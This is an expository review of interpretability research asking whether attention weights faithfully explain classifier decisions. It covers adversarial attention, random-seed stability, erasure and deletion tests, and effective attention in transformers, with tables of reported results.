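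The table gives one score per model, and some of the drops are small enough to come from random variation in training. Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not the Sarthak Jain of the earlier paper) trained similar BiLSTMs ten times each for *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019). Accuracy on IMDB had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 × √2 = 1.9 points. F1 behaves much like accuracy in a balanced dataset, so the IMDB drop of 2.3 points could easily be chance. The anemia drop of 3.9 points is less likely to be chance because accuracy on that dataset varied by only 0.5 points. The diabetes result is harder to judge because only a fifth of the test notes are positive, and F1 can then vary more than accuracy.

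This baseline involves training a new network, so it shows only whether the task requires attention. A network that learned with attention may still rely on its attention weights, even if another network can do the task without them.

### Eight training runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the texts. Training the same design with different seeds gives different models, usually with similar accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their model with eight seeds to see how much variation in attention weights is normal before calling any alternative weights extreme. They measured how much each text's weights varied using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as before.

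On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar from run to run. In the diabetes data, they were fairly arbitrary for notes without diabetes, the same notes for which Jain and Wallace could change the weights almost freely. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the alternative weights for these notes are less impressive than they looked, because ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot. That is a fair criticism of the earlier experiment, but the variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation, since a doctor who retrained the model could see different words highlighted in the same note.

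### Attention weights as guides for a simpler network

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. They gave each text a fixed set of attention weights, in both training and testing, and compared four sources for those weights. One source was an adversarial BiLSTM that they had trained to attend to different positions from the original. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the F1 score of a system that always answers "positive", calculated from the class sizes.

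| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Always "positive" | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

The word-level network scored higher with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the difference on SST was only 0.007. On diabetes, the BiLSTM's weights gave nearly twice the score of uniform weights. With the adversarial weights, the network scored lower on SST than a system that does not use the text. These results are good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary and that they tend to fall on words that carry information about the class.

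The exception is the Anemia dataset, where the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that these weights differed less from the originals than on the other datasets, with an average divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61. They suggest that a few telling words in each note are hard to replace. This explanation seems weak, because a divergence of 0.58 is still large when the maximum is 0.69. A long note may mention the condition in several places, so two very different sets of weights could both emphasize informative words.

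Weights can be useful guides without marking informative words, and the guide test cannot rule this out. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the positions it favours can themselves convey the class. Bibal and colleagues describe a related effect, which Bai and colleagues identified in 2021 and called a combinatorial shortcut. If every document contains the same meaningless tokens A, B and C, a network can learn to treat one of them as a sign of the positive class. Weights that favoured A in positive texts and B in negative ones would then let the word-level network classify well, even though the tokens carry no information about the document.

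### A model trained to attend elsewhere

The fourth test answers the objection about trained weights directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model *a* to imitate the predictions of the base model *b* while moving its attention away. For each text, training minimises

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the total variation distance between the two predictions. The second rewards divergence between the two sets of attention weights, and λ sets how much that divergence counts relative to a change in the prediction. The same parameters must work for every text, unlike in the earlier search.

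The next table shows the adversarial models with the best F1 among those whose average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model exceeded 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversarial model | Change in prediction (TVD) | Divergence of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
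| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Picking the best models by their test scores slightly overstates their performance, but the differences in F1 are tiny. So one network can attend to quite different positions across a whole dataset and still predict equally well, as Jain and Wallace had supposed.

How much F1 falls as attention moves further from the original weights depends on the dataset. On IMDB, the divergence could rise to 0.615 with F1 still at 0.905. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the divergence, most of the curves were convex, meaning that attention could move a long way before the predictions changed much. Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had achieved larger divergences with smaller changes in predictions than any trained model, so it had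 considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. In a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the divergence in attention from 0.150 to 0.514, while the change in predictions stayed at 0.036. Predictions changed by 0.032 even with λ = 0, when training did not reward any change in attention. Yet SST was the dataset where attention hardly varied between ordinary training runs. Training can therefore repeatedly produce nearly the same attention weights even though good predictions do not require them.

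An adversarial model may use different words from the base model, so its existence does not prove that the base model's attention map is wrong. Bibal and colleagues recount a more damaging experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used these words, but the words no longer appeared on the attention map, and people who looked at it wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

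### How many top words change between runs

Eight seeds had shown that attention can vary between runs, and Madhyastha and Jain measured the variation in more detail. They trained BiLSTMs and convolutional networks, which combine each word with a few neighbours, on mostly the same datasets. For each test text, they took the 20% of words with the most attention in one run, set A, and compared them with set B from another run by the Jaccard distance:

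J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a 20-word sentence, each set has four words. If the two sets share three words, they contain five different words in total, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 40%.

Madhyastha and Jain report that on average 40–60% of the most important words differ between seeds. If these figures are Jaccard distances, two runs share between 57% and 75% of their top words. Two random selections would share 20%, a distance of about 89%. The maps are therefore far more alike than they would be by chance, but a reader can expect a quarter or more of the highlighted words to change from one run to the next. The diabetes data were again among the least stable. Repeating the attention experiments with 100 seeds gave similar patterns, which is reassuring because the 45 pairs formed by ten runs come from only ten independent runs.

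Gradients and LIME, which do not read their scores from the attention layer, were unstable in much the same way. Madhyastha and Jain take this as a warning about all such explanations, because they expect the reasons for a decision to be roughly the same whatever the seed. The instability could also mean that the models themselves differ. If a complaint contains both "broken" and "never again", the model from one run may rely on the first and the model from another run on the second, so faithful explanations of the two models would disagree.

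They also reduced the variation by keeping a running average of the network's parameters, which they updated after every batch of training texts. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), they continued training from that average. In one case this cut the divergence between attention maps by about 60%. The texts were the same, so the extra stability came entirely from the training procedure and is not new evidence about which words separate the classes.

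Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, treat stability as part of faithfulness. They repeated the seed test with a simpler recurrent network and found that attention on SST was unstable, unlike in Wiegreffe and Pinter's BiLSTM. To fix this, they propose a substitute for attention that gives similar predictions and top-ranked words, and they require that small changes to its weights barely affect the output. Ideally, they say, changes of any size would have no effect. But then the output would not depend on the attention weights, which is what Jain and Wallace regarded as the problem. Stability alone also doesn't make a map faithful, since one that never changes would be perfectly stable even if it had little to do with the model.

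### Repeated runs of transformers

All these experiments used a single attention layer, apart from some of the tests of SEAT. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-like transformers from scratch in 26 configurations, most of them 50 times. The heads of a layer have no fixed order, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. The researchers matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, using the cosine similarity of their attention matrices, which is 1 when the matrices are identical.

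In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In the deeper models, similarity rose when Bali and colleagues used an optimiser that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and this change barely affected how well the models predicted text.

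A similarity of 0.70 indicates less agreement than it seems to, because attention weights are never negative, which pushes cosine similarity up. Suppose two heads each put 0.7 of their weight on the first token and 0.3 on one other token, but that other token is different for each head. Their similarity is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, even though the first token is the only one they both put weight on. Taking the best match among all heads in the layer raises the similarity further.

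*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that, in the Pythia family of language models, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a similar stage of training across random seeds, typically between steps 512 and 2,000. Their location in the network varied considerably from seed to seed.

### Stable patterns that are not real differences

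Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested how stable explanations are across training runs on a task where they knew which word determined the class. They created 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class always contained "John" and the other "James", and fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, RoBERTa, with 200 different seeds. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output score back through the network, instead of raw attention. For each of 80 texts, they took 100 equally accurate models and correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. The correlation was close to 1, and nearly all the relevance fell on the name.

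They then replaced "James" with a random word. Now only the absence of "John" marked the second class, so no word in those sentences could explain the decision. Random explanations would have a correlation of about 0, but the explanations from the hundred models had a correlation of around 0.7. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence, and next to the replaced word, seemed to receive more relevance than the rest. The models had all started from the same pretrained network, which may have contributed to the agreement.

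Retraining with different seeds shows only whether the attention map depends on the seed. If the map changes between runs, it cannot be a fixed property of the data, and a biologist or doctor should not draw conclusions about a disease from a single run. If the map stays the same, the training run probably didn't cause it, but the architecture, pretraining or dataset still could have. For example, the website footer that appeared in most complaints would receive attention in every run, because every run learns from the same complaints.

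The same limit applies to group tests. Suppose the average attention to some region is higher in class A than in class B in all ten training runs. If the direction were a coin toss in each run, all ten would agree, in either direction, with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. This is strong evidence against an accident of training. But the ten runs share one dataset, so the experimenter needs patients or texts from another source to rule out an accident of the dataset.

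### The state of the dispute

Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason to discard attention maps as plausible explanations, but agreed that their adversarial models should concern anyone seeking the one faithful account of a decision. In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they said they could not tell with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and advised testing each task separately.

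Later work supported this caution. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that changing attention weights matters much more in tasks with a second text, such as translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, than when a recurrent network classifies a single text. Most of the original dispute concerned that single-text case. Bibal and colleagues also found that researchers had not agreed on how to measure faithfulness, and that they usually tested one or two tasks of their own choice with different architectures, which makes their conclusions hard to compare.

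Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used mutual information, which requires neither gradients nor deletions. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is 0 when the two are independent. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the states at that rank across all texts and the model's output. They then used a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks to check whether higher-ranked states were more informative.

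The average τ was 0.92 for a BiLSTM with Bahdanau and colleagues' additive attention. Across all the encoders tested, it was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for a simplified form of the dot-product attention used in transformers. Training an adversary with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss function lowered τ by only 0.02 to 0.09. On AG News, τ fell by 0.05 even though the divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.664, close to the maximum.

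Wen and colleagues see this as a sign that attention is robust. It also means that two models can have almost entirely different maps and both score well, so a high τ does not identify one map as the explanation. The measure also applies to hidden states rather than words, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that linking the output to the input words requires further analysis.

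## Removing what the model attends to

Someone who sees a word highlighted on an attention map will probably expect the prediction to change if that word is removed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, checked this with erasure tests on text classifiers they had already trained. They mainly recorded whether the model's decision changed, whereas Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out correlations compared whole rankings of words.

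### Removing one sentence

Their main model, a hierarchical attention network, attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences of the text. Serrano and Smith tested only the weights on the sentences. One network sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and three others predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. The test has four steps:

1. Record the model's output for a text.
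2. Set the largest attention weight to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to 1 again. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Run the classification layer again with the new weights.
4. Do the same with a randomly chosen sentence instead, and compare the two effects.

Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens during training. The table gives Serrano and Smith's figures for the share of texts in which each removal changed the decision.

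| Dataset | Average sentences | Only the top sentence | Only the random sentence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

Removing the top sentence changed the decision two to five times as often as removing a random one, a difference too large to be due to chance. In the Yahoo test set of 50,000 questions, about 4,350 decisions changed only when the top sentence was removed, and about 650 changed only when the random one was. If these two outcomes were equally likely, the gap between their counts would have a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The actual gap of 3,700 is 52 times that.

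Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising for texts with so few sentences. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence, so any one of them is enough to identify, for example, a question about sports.

They also compared how much each removal changed the output probabilities. Removing the top sentence nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were almost equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two effects were often about the same size.

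A short calculation shows how a large weight can have a small effect. The last layer of these networks is linear, so apart from a constant, the score of a class is S = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the score that sentence i would produce if it had all the attention. Removing sentence i and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

αᵢ(S − vᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

The attention weight αᵢ is only one factor in this expression. If vᵢ equals the weighted average S, removing the sentence changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.9. This happens when all the sentence vectors support the class equally, which is also why shuffling the weights can have little effect in a BiLSTM.

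### Removing sentences until the decision changes

Because removing a single sentence rarely changed a decision, Serrano and Smith also removed sentences one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. If attention weights ranked the sentences by importance, this should take few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of sentences whose removal changes the decision, but a text of 20 sentences has about a million possible sets, so they compared the attention order with three other orders instead. If another order often needs fewer removals, the set removed in attention order is often not the smallest.

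One order was random. Another used the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, which is high for a sentence if more attention to it would make the model more confident. The last multiplied this gradient by the attention weight. Serrano and Smith left out texts with a single item and those where the decision never changed, even after they replaced everything with a vector of zeros.

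Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering by gradient worked much better. Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with encoders, including "flat" ones that attend directly to all the words of a text. In ten of the 16, ordering by gradient required fewer removals than ordering by attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient required fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by attention often required slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

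In flat networks with a recurrent encoder, the decision often changed only after a large share of the words was removed, whatever the order of removal, although the texts usually had hundreds of words and most weights were tiny. With an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed much sooner. With no encoder, they changed sooner still, and ordering words by attention worked about as well as ordering them by the gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their averaging encoder. The recurrent encoder improved accuracy on Yahoo Answers only from 72.3% to 75.5%, so models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how informative their attention weights are.

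Serrano and Smith call their test the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, since it ignores everything before the attention layer. They also warn that whether a decision changes is too coarse a measure for translation or language modelling, where almost any intervention might change the output. They add that transformers may behave differently.

### Shuffled attention in other tasks and in transformers

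Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) extended the tests to such models in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They trained recurrent networks on three kinds of task, then shuffled the attention weights at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for every task except translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

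| Task | Dataset | Learned attention | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one text | SST | 83.4 | 1.7 |
| | IMDB | 90.7 | 5.1 |
| | AG News | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| | Yelp | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | SNLI | 75.7 | 41.0 |
| | MultiNLI | 61.1 | 27.6 |
| Answering questions about a text | CNN news | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| Translating English to German | Multi30k | 31.3 (BLEU) | 29.7 |

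Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the networks compute their weights. In a network that classifies single texts, a word's score depends only on its hidden state and on parameters that are the same for every text. They compare this to a gate, a network component that scales a signal by a number computed from that signal, and argue that such weights do not show the reasons for a prediction. When a network takes two texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other.

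The comparison with a gate does not fully explain the small losses, because a network can depend heavily on its gates. The large losses are easier to explain. In the basic two-text design that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states. The second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights, so shuffling them removes nearly all the information the classifier gets about it. Accuracy on SNLI falls to 34.7%, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. This shows that the model needs its attention weights for this task, but not that the word with the highest weight was the reason for any particular answer.

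For transformers, Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model, for the classification and two-text tasks, and used Vaswani and colleagues' original design for translation. They shuffled the attention weights of one layer, then of two, and so on. This substantially lowered performance in all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. They explain that a transformer computes each weight from a pair of tokens, so the comparison with a gate does not apply.

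The transformer's structure also gives a reason to expect this result. The classification token receives information from the other words only through attention, so shuffling the attention weights in several layers disrupts nearly all communication between words. Zeroing one weight in the last layer would be a much milder intervention, and a transformer might withstand it as easily as a BiLSTM does. The experiment shows that attention weights matter in transformers, but it doesn't test any individual attention map.

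Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, people judged the words relevant in 84% of examples with the original attention weights, but in only 12% after the weights were shuffled. The model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly after shuffling, compared with 91% before, so most of its predictions did not require the attention pattern that people found plausible. In a question-answering task, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

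### Attended words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative, but attention marks both phrases in the same way.

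In a simplified version, a model attends to three words with weights of 0.5 for "good", 0.4 for "horrible" and 0.1 for "food". Their values for the negative class are −1, 4 and 0. The score is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 that the review is negative. If one removes "good" and rescales the other weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the score rises to 3.2 and the probability to 0.96, so the word with the most attention had made the negative prediction less likely. Removing "horrible" instead lowers the probability to 0.30.

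The faithfulness violation test counts how often this happens. It takes the part x* of the input that has the largest explanation weight w(x*), ignoring the sign, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its prediction when that part is removed:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

A violation occurs when w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. For raw attention, this means removing the most attended part makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues removed parts in three ways (cutting them out, setting the attention on them to zero, and replacing them with a mask) and averaged the results. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The table compares raw attention with three scores that also use the gradient with respect to the attention weight. VQA 2.0 contains questions about photographs.

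| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

If removing the top part were equally likely to raise or lower confidence, the violation rate would be 50%, so raw attention does somewhat better than chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be able to show whether a part raises or lowers confidence. The second row supports this, because it keeps the same top part as raw attention and only allows its score to be negative. But the third row shows a similar or larger improvement without any negative scores, because the gradient selects a different part. This test therefore shows two defects in raw attention, which lacks a sign and often selects the wrong part.

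The test doesn't account for the size of the effect. A rise in confidence from 0.970 to 0.971 counts as a violation just like a rise from 0.75 to 0.96, and the results for hierarchical networks suggest that tiny effects are common. A violation can also occur when the output depends strongly on the highlighted part, as it did on "good" in the example. A map that highlights this word shows that dependence correctly. It misleads only readers who take the highlighted words as reasons for the verdict, which is how people usually read such maps.

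### Inputs the model never met in training

All these tests assume that a change in the output is due to the missing information. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe a well-known objection, which they attribute to Hooker and colleagues. A review with words removed, or a photograph with black squares, may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's probability may then fall because the input is strange, even if the removed part was unimportant. An important part can also seem unimportant if the model happens to give a confident answer to a meaningless input.

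The objection is most serious for tests that remove many parts in sequence, because the input becomes less natural at every step. Serrano and Smith's rescaling keeps the weighted sum within a familiar range, but their last steps still leave only the sentences ranked as unimportant. Removing parts in random order is a partial control, because it also damages the input. If removal in attention order lowers the probability much faster, the unnatural input alone is less likely to explain the drop. It still could, though, since removing a few large connected regions may make the input less natural than removing scattered points does.

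In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation must meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the intervention belongs to a "training-supported" family, so the altered states it produces either occurred during training or are ones the model was explicitly trained to handle.

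Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masked words by design. Its training masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. A token's importance is the drop in an output's score when that token is masked. Because the model was trained on many texts with masked tokens, it does not have to extrapolate when another token is masked.

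This is a good standard, but few models in the attention literature meet it, and a finished model needs further training to do so. Random masks also cover some patterns poorly. For example, a test that hides exactly the 30% of words with the highest attention creates texts that random masking would almost never produce. A model that has learned to fill gaps may also infer a missing word from its neighbours, in which case the test measures only what the word adds to its context.

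### Breast scans and wafer maps

Two image studies from 2026, both using deletion curves, show how much the method of removal can matter. The experimenter removes image regions in the order given by an importance map, most important first, records the probability of a class after each step, and computes the area under the curve. If the probability stays at 0.9 until half of the image is gone and then stays at 0.1, the area is 0.5. A good map produces a fast drop and a small area. An insertion curve starts with an empty image and adds the most important regions first, so a good map produces a large area.

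In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a transformer that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They used 1,022 scans, keeping 116 for testing, and put each patient's scans in only one part of the data. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57%. They compared attention with several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients for one class.

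They removed regions either by painting them black or by attention masking, which blocks the selected patches inside the transformer so that no artificial pixel values enter the computation. With black paint, random order and Grad-CAM had nearly the same deletion area, 0.355 and 0.347. With attention masking, the areas were 0.512 and 0.336. The black regions probably disturbed the model so much that the order of removal no longer mattered. The next table gives the attention-masking results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

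| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) | 0.505 (0.471–0.539) |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 (0.390–0.425) | 0.562 (0.524–0.601) |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 (0.392–0.433) | 0.565 (0.527–0.602) |
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.637 (0.605–0.669) |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 (0.445–0.504) | 0.528 (0.488–0.569) |

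Both attention maps did clearly better than random order in the deletion test, and less clearly so in the insertion test. Rollout did no better than the last layer alone. Grad-CAM for one class did best, but Grad-CAM averaged over all classes did worse than attention in the deletion test. Poolpol and colleagues infer that gradient methods do better partly because they can target a specific class, which attention maps cannot do.

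*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) studies wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc are faulty. Jia and colleagues trained four types of network, each with three random seeds, to recognise nine defect patterns. They explained a vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, with attention rollout and the other three networks with Grad-CAM. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, the background value.

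Over 594 test results per network type, the mean deletion area was 0.211 for rollout, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the other three. Cohen's d was −1.13 and −1.21 relative to the two convolutional networks and −0.95 relative to Swin-Tiny, a transformer that processes images in local windows, although the abstract gives an absolute d above 1.1 for all three comparisons. The 594 results come from only three trained networks per type, so they are not independent, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the difference appeared in every training run, with averages of 0.188, 0.221 and 0.223 for rollout and at least 0.41 for every run of the other network types.

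These comparisons mix differences between maps with differences between networks, since some networks may lose confidence faster no matter what is removed. Tests within ViT-Tiny avoid this problem. On one of its training runs, rollout had an area of 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random order. Grad-CAM applied to the same type of network scored 0.492, no better than random order, and last-layer attention alone scored 0.367. RISE, which estimates importance from the model's responses to 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image, had the best score, 0.093.

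Jia and colleagues then repeated the deletion test but blurred the selected pixels instead of setting them to zero.

| Network and map | Set to zero | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The large advantage of rollout disappeared. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves traces of the defect, so marking the cluster precisely does little to raise a map's score. This explanation is plausible for wafer maps, where zero has a natural meaning. It also means that the very large effect sizes apply to a particular combination of network, map and removal method, not to rollout in general.

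On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of intact and damaged objects, rollout came last even when Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero. Its deletion area was 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the other networks. But an inspector would probably have preferred rollout's map, because it overlapped best with the true outline of the damage. Its intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141. These figures come from a single training run, and the transformer was also the least accurate classifier.

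Both studies found that attention maps can identify regions that matter to the model better than chance, and that another method can do better still. In both, the ranking of methods also depended on how regions were removed. Their results differ on Grad-CAM, which was among the best methods for the MRI transformer but useless for ViT-Tiny.

### Attention or saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that the debate about attention overlooks an obvious alternative, saliency methods, which include gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the removal of single words. The goal of most of the studies is to find which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed saliency methods for exactly this purpose. Bastings and Filippova consider it, for this goal and user, "impossible to make an argument in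 favor of using attention".

Their best argument is that a saliency method usually follows the computation all the way from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step, after the encoder has already mixed information from the words. They also reject the defence that attention is convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when those researchers could use the gradients directly.

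Bastings and Filippova admit that some saliency methods are unreliable and do not endorse a particular one. They distinguish sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much a word contributed to a given output. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives a measure of saliency. Madsen and colleagues object that any gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent. These effects can differ widely in a highly nonlinear network.

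The later experiments support only part of the case against attention. Raw attention did badly in the violation test, as Bastings and Filippova would expect. But attention multiplied by its gradient was the best method on almost all models, ahead of two methods that use only input gradients. Serrano and Smith's combined order also often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. For ViT-Tiny on wafer maps, rollout beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about what a model's decision depends on, and some researchers now train models that use these weights to predict the effect of removal.

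For a developer who wants to know which words or regions a prediction depended on, raw attention is still a poor default. A gradient takes little more computation and can be specific to one class. Removing parts of the input tests this dependence more directly, if the model still works properly with parts missing. The ranking of methods changed between wafer maps and photographs, and between zeroed and blurred pixels, so the developer should compare methods on the actual model, include a random order, and remove input in more than one way.

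## Attention patterns that come from the architecture

Some attention patterns appear for nearly every input a transformer processes. They come from the way the network computes attention, so collecting more samples only makes them look better established. In a comparison of two classes, such a pattern is a learning artifact, which means it comes from the architecture, the training run or an accident of the dataset rather than from a real difference between the classes.

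### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose value vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give the output (0.7, 0.3). Weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same output, because the first two tokens have the same value vector. The two attention maps highlight different tokens, but the rest of the network receives the same input and makes the same prediction.

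Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that with long inputs, attention weights can change without changing the output, even when no two value vectors are equal. If an input has n tokens and each value vector has d entries, with n greater than d, the value vectors are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with nonzero coefficients adds up to zero. Adding those coefficients to the attention weights leaves the output unchanged. Because the new weights must still sum to 1, they can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions. In BERT, d is 64, so there are at least 63 such directions for 128 tokens and 447 for 512.

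These alternative weights keep the output exactly constant, whereas Jain and Wallace's kept it nearly constant. But the proof does not guarantee that they differ much from the original weights. Softmax weights are always positive, so they can change by some amount before one becomes negative. That amount may be very small when one token has nearly all the attention, because the other weights are then close to zero.

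Brunner and colleagues removed the ambiguity by defining effective attention. The null space of the value matrix V contains every set of coefficients x for which xV = 0. Effective attention is what remains of a row of weights a after subtracting its projection onto the null space:

effective attention = a − projection of a onto the null space of V

In the example, the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1, 0). The projection of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) onto it is (0.25, −0.25, 0), and subtracting this leaves an effective attention of (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). The weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) give the same result. A token with a value vector of zero has an effective attention of zero, however large its raw weight. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

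On Wikipedia passages, the correlation between BERT's raw and effective attention was 1 for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and fell as the inputs got longer. Raw attention had a peak in the middle layers at the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and a sharp peak in the last layers at punctuation marks. Both peaks disappeared in effective attention.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and replaced raw attention with effective attention at test time. They trained a network on 400 hand-labelled attention maps and used it to sort 1,000 others by visual pattern. On a paraphrase task, the share of maps with vertical stripes, where most tokens attend to the same position (usually a separator), fell from 46.7% to 16.6%. The share with blocks, where tokens attend within one of the two sentences,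 rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. In the last layer, weight moved from separators and punctuation to nouns, verbs and pronouns on most tasks.

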